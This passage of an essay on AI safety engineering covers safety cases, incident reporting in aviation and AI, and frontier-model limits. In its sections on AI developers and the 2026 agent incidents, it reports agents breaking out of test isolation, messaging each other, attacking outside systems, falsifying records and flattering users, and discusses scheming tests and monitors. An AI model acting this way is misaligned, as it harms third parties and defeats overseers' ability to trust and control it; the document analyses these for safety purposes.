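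Dobbe also discusses the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk classification system. Many families ran up large debts, and some lost their homes. Dobbe thinks the authorities would have spotted the danger if their analysis had included what a false accusation does to a family. They could then have required a proper way for families to challenge a decision. A more accurate model might have led to fewer false accusations, but it would not have given the families who were still wrongly accused a way to defend themselves.

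This is persuasive for systems with a known use, like the one in the Netherlands. General-purpose models are harder to analyse because they have no fixed use. A company that releases a language model can't draw one control diagram that covers a pharmacist, a teenager doing homework and a programmer whose agent can delete files. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use. Dobbe accepts that AI's flexibility makes his methods hard to apply, and suggests that they may be most useful for deciding when not to use AI.

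Researchers have partly avoided the problem by analysing narrower uses. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for an image generator, so they analysed how people use it to make and publish a particular storyboard. Carlucci and colleagues studied a general-purpose model only in its work on one company's code. A hospital that buys a language model can likewise limit its analysis to how its own pharmacy uses the model.

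Someone at home who asks an ordinary chatbot about a drug dose has no pharmacist to check the answer and no ordering software to enforce a maximum. If each of the developer's customers analyses only its own use of the model, nobody analyses this kind of use. The developer is in the best position to do so, because it can see from conversations that people ask such questions. It can't analyse every use, but it could start with the most common and the most dangerous ones.

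## Safety cases and their critics

When a hospital decides whether to use its drug-dose assistant, it may already have a hazard analysis, test results and a list of safeguards. It still needs to explain why, taken together, these show that the assistant is safe enough. In many industries, the organisation responsible for a system has to give that explanation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

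### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a machine will injure people no more often than a given limit. The context describes where and how people will use the machine, and what the author assumes. UK government guidance on military safety cases gives staff numbers, staff training and the equipment's service life as examples of such assumptions. The author then divides the top claim into smaller claims, explains why they add up to it, and supports each with evidence. A good safety case also records the remaining doubts.

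Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a chart, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread further after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Railway companies, carmakers and the owners of high-rise buildings now write them too.

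With safety cases, the regulator states the result it wants, and the operator has to show how its design achieves it. The alternative is for the regulator to prescribe the design, for example by fixing the thickness of a pipe. Safety cases suit new technology, for which nobody has yet worked out good rules. But the regulator has to judge a different argument each time, which takes more expertise than measuring a pipe.

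The ALARP rule permits some risk if the operator shows that it is below the limit and that any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it gained. A "risk owner" in the organisation then either accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it. According to UK government guidance on approvals, an independent assessor in British defence projects reviews whether the results are reasonable, and a safety regulator decides whether to approve the activity. The approval covers only the use and setting described in the safety case.

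### A short case for the drug-dose assistant

Suppose the hospital limits the assistant to 50 common drugs and to adults with a recent kidney test. The top claim is that at most 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's proposals leads to a dangerous overdose under these conditions. These figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant proposes a dangerously high dose in at most 1 case in 500 | Pharmacists checked its proposals for 1,500 past patients, chosen at random, and found no dangerous dose |
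| Pharmacists approve at most 1 in 20 of the dangerous doses it proposes | The hospital planted 200 dangerous proposals among the real ones, and pharmacists approved 4 of them |
| The order software prevents anyone from using the assistant for other drugs or patients | Engineers tested the rule for every drug and checked the code that reads each patient's age and test dates |

The first figure comes from the rule of three, which gives 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. The second comes from 4 mistakes in 200, a rate of 2% with a 95% upper limit of about 4.5%, just under 1 in 20. An overdose requires both a dangerous proposal and a pharmacist who approves it, so the hospital multiplies the two limits and gets 1 in 10,000. The third sub-claim is there because the first two figures apply only to the approved drugs and patients.

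Suppose a reviewer notices that hospital staff wrote the 200 planted proposals and gave no reasons for the doses. The assistant does give reasons, and if these persuade pharmacists to approve half of its real mistakes, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times what the top claim allows. Engineers call such an objection a defeater. The hospital could answer it by repeating the test with the assistant's own mistakes, such as those it makes when staff give it records with the wrong weight. If pharmacists approved too many of these, the hospital would have to change the design or withdraw the claim.

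Even after a good answer, the hospital could be only about 90% confident in the result, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. At 200 proposals a day, the hospital could also have seven dangerous overdoses a year and still meet its limit. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many overdoses happen without the assistant and on what it would cost to prevent more of them.

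### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

The danger came from design decisions dating back to the 1960s, and the aircraft's safety case, finished about eighteen months before the fire, had missed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he adds that the Ministry of Defence had left the work entirely to the manufacturer.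 The people who flew and maintained the aircraft played no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this tend to look for evidence that they are right, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave found the same problem in other military safety cases, which were written to argue that the equipment was safe rather than to find out what could make it unsafe. Some of their charts were yards long.

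Nancy Leveson had similar objections to safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among these objections. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that reviewers of safety cases share the authors' bias. She prefers regulators to prescribe rules based on past experience.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation. But supporters of safety cases don't have good figures either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who consider confirmation bias a credible objection, point out that nobody has shown whether most safety activities work or are worth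 their cost.

The usual reply to the charge of confirmation bias is to make authors look for defeaters, which are objections to their own argument. Khlaaf and West say that engineers solved the problem this way long ago. An author who has to list objections can't collect only favourable evidence, and must either answer each objection or leave it visibly open. On the Nimrod, one defeater would have been that fuel might leak onto the hot pipe. This would have been hard to dismiss because the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s.

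An author who thinks the aircraft is safe may never write that objection down, so someone else must look for it too. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the review found that it had not properly checked the manufacturer's work. An independent reviewer also needs time, knowledge of the equipment and freedom to disagree. Even then, some bias probably remains. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without bias.

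Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. His review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter safety cases themselves, with help from the people who use the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The ministry kept the old name, but the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military air safety cases, has a chapter on common mistakes that draws on the Nimrod.

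### How AI developers use safety cases

AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that a developer first list the outcomes it could not accept, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and then divide the AI system into subsystems, such as a model together with the filter that monitors it. The developer next argues that no subsystem is likely to cause such an outcome by itself, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together. To support these claims, it might argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggests that governments could use safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulations.

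Much of the later work consists of sketches, in which researchers set out an argument and identify the evidence it still needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. The sketch has four main claims:

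- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
- The company's use of the agent can tolerate some errors.

The last claim means that the agent doesn't have to be perfectly honest, but it also limits the argument to work in which no single lie would be disastrous. The second claim is much harder to support, because an agent might win debates by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The sketch treats such gaps as open research problems.

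Developers have also published arguments about real models. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered whether a model could do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. They reasoned that the model would need to get round human oversight and understand its own situation, and they wrote 16 tests of these abilities. None of the models they tested did well enough to worry them, so they argued that such models were almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. An argument of this kind does not apply to a new model that passes the tests.

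Later that year, Anthropic published a broader argument about its model Claude Opus 4. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic didn't consider this enough, so it also examined the main ways sabotage could happen. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. The argument is close to an ordinary safety case, except that "very low" is not a limit anyone can check. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

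In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea from releasing models to training them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model may already be running code on the company's computers at this stage, so it could do harm long before release. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training of a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models more complex and it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI had just paused training its latest model after reports of unexpected behaviour by AI agents.

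卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, keeps it inside a closed environment and monitors what it does. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the training pauses automatically. Another member of staff writes a "dissent report", identifying flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument.

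The dissent report directly addresses confirmation bias, and it would have been useful on the Nimrod. However, its author works for the company that wants to train the model, as do the leaders who hold the vetoes. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. They say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if it is true, fear will weaken dissent reports most when the company most needs them.

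Outside reviewers depend less on the company, but they need its permission to see anything. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports a disagreement over an assessment for which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, was to place six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

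### Safety cases without a limit or a defined use

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of using the term "safety case" for something much weaker. In their view, a safety case shows that a system meets a risk limit already set for a particular use. They cite Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which a safety case helps to set the target for how robust the safeguards should be. This reverses the order, because the developer then chooses the limit while arguing that its model is safe. They also criticise companies for claiming, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or how unlikely it must be. An official used to military safety cases could mistake such a document for one and approve a system that nobody has properly assessed.

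If the hospital claimed only that the drug-dose assistant "does not cause serious overdoses", without stating a limit, nobody could say whether 4 mistakes in 200 were too many. Testers would also need a defined use to know which patients to include. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each use of a general-purpose model for the same reason.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* offers a partial reply. Safety engineers also accept arguments without numbers, and AI companies already set levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Industry standards could eventually give those levels a role like that of safety integrity levels. Developers can define some uses quite precisely. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, cover training on the company's own computers, a far narrower setting than public use of a chatbot.

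The worst outcomes are hard to quantify. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) imagines that a developer has collected evidence that its model is not scheming. He might then put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To bring the existential risk down to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1, which he thinks would be quite difficult to get.

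These are one person's rough judgements, and someone else could start from a very different figure. But because Greenblatt names a limit, readers can see that the evidence doesn't show it has been met. A developer that named no limit could present the same evidence as reassuring. Khlaaf and West are therefore right that a safety case needs a limit, even if developers can't yet show that they meet it.

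### Comparison with established practice

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance in York, wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to compare AI safety cases with those in older industries. Their main criticism is that AI researchers mostly argue about a finished model. The developer tests it, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe to release. Test flights are only part of the safety case for an aircraft. Engineers also rely on the decisions they made throughout its design, and they keep revising the case until the aircraft goes out of service.

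This criticism is particularly serious for frontier models, because they can sometimes recognise a test. If a model behaved differently during its tests, a developer with only test results has little left to rely on. Records of what went into the training data, and why, don't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in individual arguments. In one, evidence appears directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why it supports the claim. The explanation matters because a model might fail a set of hacking tests for reasons that don't apply to a real attacker, such as a lack of time or tools.

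Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two risks, that the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it might deceive its developers about its goals. For each, they look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, since it can't remove every relevant fact from the training data. This training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

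This gives the developer more places to catch a mistake than a test just before release would. But the top claim has no number, so Khlaaf and West's objection applies to it too. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP helps here, but it is hard to see how. No finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so under that rule the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

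Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they defend safety cases against two criticisms from AI research. Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case distorts people's judgement and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues say that under British military rules a developer needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk, and that the British military keeps assessing equipment until it goes out of service. They think both criticisms fit AI safety cases better than those in older industries. However, practice in those industries has sometimes been just as bad, as the Nimrod shows.

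### Where the system ends

Before engineers write a safety case, they have to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that if they draw this boundary too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They also have to state the system's operating domain, and they usually assess its intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

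Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, argues that for highly capable AI these steps quickly lead to unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study the same problems under the name "agent foundations", roughly the theory of what agents and goals are and how agents relate to the world. Long thinks that until these researchers make progress, it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering methods to such systems, or whether those methods would work.

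The drug-dose assistant has a fairly clear boundary, which includes the model, the order software and the pharmacists but not the patients. The boundary is harder to draw for a much more capable agent that can write software, start copies of itself and pay people to do things. If its developer leaves the copies outside the boundary, the safety case doesn't cover what they do. If the developer includes everything the agent might influence, the boundary could include much of the internet. The agent can also change the conditions it works in, which a car hardly ever does. And if the agent might work against its developer, an attack could come from inside the system.

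These difficulties have arisen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and had been communicating, although they were supposed to be isolated. A safety case that assumed each agent was a separate system and the test environment was closed would have been wrong on both points.

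An engineer could reply that this was a failure of containment, which better security can fix without a theory of agency. That is plausible for an agent with narrow permissions, such as one that can read a single database and has no internet connection. Its developer can draw the boundary around what the agent can reach and hire people to try to break through it. The reply becomes weaker as the agent gets more access and becomes better at finding ways out. A developer that can't say where such an agent's influence ends could restrict it until the answer is clear, but that would make the agent much less useful.

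## Learning from incidents after release

A safety case covers only the hazards someone has thought of, and even a tolerable risk sometimes causes harm. An industry that accepts such risks has to learn from its failures, because a failure can reveal a hazard nobody listed or show that a known one is more common than engineers estimated. The lesson also has to reach the people who could prevent the next accident. Before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at another plant had faced the same kind of valve failure and made the same mistake, but the lesson did not reach the people who needed it.

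### How aviation collects warnings

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. A few weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a similar accident and told their company, but NASA (2021) explains that there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines.

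In April 1976 the FAA and NASA, the US space agency, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works. A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees or causes something dangerous sends a report to NASA, which neither employs airline pilots nor regulates them. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and may phone the reporter for details. If a hazard needs action, they alert an organisation that can fix it, without naming anyone. They return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

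People who report incidents also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and neither do people with another violation in the previous five years.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that marks closed pavement, so that pilots would not think the pavement was in use.

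In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't enforce its recommendations, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft until the owner has fixed a fault. After the two 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the fleet. The FAA let it fly again in late 2020 only with software that compares readings from two sensors instead of relying on one.

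The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, is concerned about worldwide delays in completing the accident reports that international rules require, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### How much credit the reports deserve

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s. MIT News gives the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding up to 2017, from research by Arnold Barnett, and for the most recent period.

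| Years | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, but the reports can't account for all of that. NASA's system covers only the United States, and other countries copied it later, starting with Britain in 1982. American airlines were also getting safer before it existed. *Airline Safety*, a study of the years to 1986, found that the risk of death per flight on the main US domestic airlines had fallen by a factor of ten since the early 1960s and by a factor of four since the early 1970s, so it must have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 before NASA received its first report. Engines, radar and pilot training improved too, and regulators made airlines fit devices that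 warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

Individual alerts clearly led to repairs, but nobody can say how many accidents those repairs prevented. Collecting many reports also does not guarantee further progress. The accident rate, which includes non-fatal accidents, has hardly changed in recent years. It was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 1.31 (IATA, 2026).

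### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose the hospital's drug-dose assistant makes 200 dangerous proposals in a year, and pharmacists report 20 of them. The hospital then promises not to punish anyone who reports a problem, and fixes the faults it hears about. The next year the assistant makes 100 dangerous proposals, half as many as before, but pharmacists report 60, three times as many.

If the hospital received no reports, it is much more likely that the pharmacists had stopped reporting errors, as employees often do under a zero target, than that the assistant had stopped making them.

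The FAA advises against using NASA's reports to measure trends. The reports are voluntary, analysts don't verify most of them, and they cover only some of the reportable events. In 2020 the number of reports fell from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA (2021) attributes to the pandemic's effect on air traffic. The drop was therefore not a sign that flying had become safer. The reports are still useful for finding hazards, because that doesn't require knowing how common the hazards are.

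### Warnings that people get used to

An organisation can receive a warning and still ignore it. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. From 1981 engineers sometimes found damaged rings after a flight. They analysed the damage and decided that it was within a safe margin, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. On a cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing seven astronauts.

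The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Perrow objected that this explanation replaces power with culture. The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers had advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. Vaughan's idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one, because every complex machine has faults that engineers reasonably accept. An organisation can partly solve this problem by writing down its limits in advance and recording each time it relaxes one.

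Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control called them "high-reliability organisations". Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits these organisations share, such as treating small failures as signs of larger ones and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. In one well-known case, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the airborne aircraft while the crew searched the deck, and the next day the commander publicly praised the sailor.

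The main criticism is that the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. They didn't compare them with similar organisations that failed, so they couldn't show that these habits caused the good records. A good record can also be partly luck. The US had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but when the political scientist Scott Sagan examined its control of nuclear weapons, he found a series of near misses from which the military had often learned little.

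Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, wants organisations to study success as well as failure. If a task fails once in 10,000 times, an investigator who looks only at the failure ignores 9,999 cases in which people adapted to interruptions, missing information and faulty equipment. Hollnagel calls the usual focus on failure Safety-I and his addition to it Safety-II. Leveson replies that he misdescribes safety engineering, which she says has always analysed how a system should work and doesn't wait for accidents. Skilful successes are also hard to tell from lucky ones. NASA's engineers had studied the shuttle's successful flights and taken reassurance from them.

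### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI had early warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both of which were prohibited. In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal software service. Security staff repaired the service and tightened its controls, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Within days the agents were in contact again, and they then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

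*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to the restart. Security staff had known about the messages for weeks and had advised that the tests could continue. Singh worries that repairing a service can become enough reason to carry on. He wants a safety team with the power to block a restart, and a written record of the reasons for each restart.

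The case resembles Challenger in that staff accepted a warning sign, but the people who led the repair in July didn't know about the message board or what it meant. In that respect the case is closer to the TWA crash, where a warning existed but never reached the people who needed it. A power to withhold restarts would help only if the team that held it got such warnings.

OpenAI named several causes. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents also adopted goals from other agents. The company had run the test without its usual safeguards and without the monitoring that it estimated would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

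OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring for such tests and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and urged other developers to search their own records. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

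Anthropic first thought that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from several points partway through its attack and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames reckless pursuit of the task and a biased reading of the evidence, though it couldn't find a single root cause in training.

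Another of the models stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. This looks like the kind of success Hollnagel wants people to study. But when the researchers restarted that model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic paused some of its tests and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to state what each model may do, check that the model can't reach the internet, and confirm that every task has a solution.

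### How AI investigations compare with aviation

| | US aviation | The 2026 agent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A public board investigates accidents and publishes what it finds | Companies invited the investigators and agreed the terms with them |
| Completeness | Airlines must report accidents, and staff can report near misses in confidence | Companies searched their own records |
| Duty to act | The FAA can ground an aircraft until its owner fixes a fault | Companies chose their own remedies and decided when to restart |

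The outside investigators at OpenAI were two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's own investigation worked, and whether its planned remedies would be effective. An air accident investigator working under similar terms could describe a crash in detail, but could not check whether the manufacturer's repair would prevent another.

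OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any important cuts. They admit that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

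Such rights don't always affect the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. For the agent incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its staff and a wide range of transcripts for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

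Investigators of AI incidents have a large advantage over those who study plane crashes, because they can replay part of an incident under different conditions. Anthropic could restart its models in the middle of an attack and change what they saw. The records are also very detailed, but Wijk and colleagues had too much to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records.

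The National Academies recommend that an independent body analyse the causes of incidents in safety-critical systems that use machine learning, and that some process force the owners of systems already in use to remove those causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to its origin in training and judge the developer's remedies, which could take months. These investigations would supply the analysis, but someone would still need the power to make a company act on it.

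### What incident databases can measure

Several public databases record AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies heavily on news reports. METR (2026) keeps a collection of incidents involving AI agents and rates each one by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to hide this.

Like NASA's reports, these collections can help a hospital find hazards for its own analysis, and one good example is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. But journalists tend to write about dramatic cases at well-known companies, and may never hear of a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches.

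The databases can't show whether AI is becoming safer, because they don't record exposure, such as the number of conversations or hours of use. In aviation, for example, IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, 16% more than the 2021–2025 average of 44. But airlines also made more flights, 38.7 million of them, and the accident rate was only 4% above its average. Without the number of flights, an increase due mostly to more flying would have looked like a decline in safety.

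Even a company that knows its exposure has to decide which uses to count in an incident rate. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. Its first search covered 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among them, or about one in 23,500. The second rate is a better measure of the danger of such tests, and the first is closer to the danger across all the work that Anthropic searched. They differ by a factor of almost 3,000, so an incident rate means little unless the developer says which uses it counted.

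### Releasing in stages and withdrawing a model

Trying a new model on a few users first limits the damage only if the developer looks for the right faults. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to ChatGPT on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The trial had missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

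A developer can withdraw a model quickly when it runs on the developer's own computers, because one replacement reaches every user at once. But if the hospital's assistant is suddenly withdrawn, pharmacists need another way to check doses, so the hospital should keep the previous version or a manual procedure ready. A developer may also hesitate to withdraw a faulty model if it knows its customers have no fallback.

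Neither measure addresses harm that occurs before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A developer therefore also needs to expand internal use in stages, for example by testing a new model with few agents and narrow permissions before running thousands of agents.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. This lets outsiders study the model and keep using it if the developer closes, but the developer can't recall the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people can keep the old one or remove the model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that ThreatDown, a security company, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose descriptions advertise a lack of safeguards, with 22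 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and downloads don't measure harm.

Staged release is still possible for these models. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse before publishing each larger one. A developer can also offer a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, the developer can never withdraw the model, even if the most serious faults come to light later.

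## Setting limits for frontier models and catastrophic harm

A developer has to judge a model's risk correctly before release if it can't withdraw the model afterwards, or if the harm could be too large to recover from. Regulators of aircraft and chemical plants have mostly worked from accidents. They saw how often people died and changed the rules if they decided that was too often. This approach wouldn't work for a failure that killed a large part of humanity, because regulators would have no record of earlier cases and there might be nobody left to change the rules afterwards.

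The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian news channel, that the head of one AI company had privately said the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate AI. The remark is second-hand and Russell did not name the speaker, but safety rules have often followed disasters.

Everyone on Earth would bear the risk of a global catastrophe, including people who never use AI and whose governments have no authority over its developers. By contrast, people who live near a chemical plant can at least complain to the regulator that approved it.

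### Extending an existing limit to everyone alive

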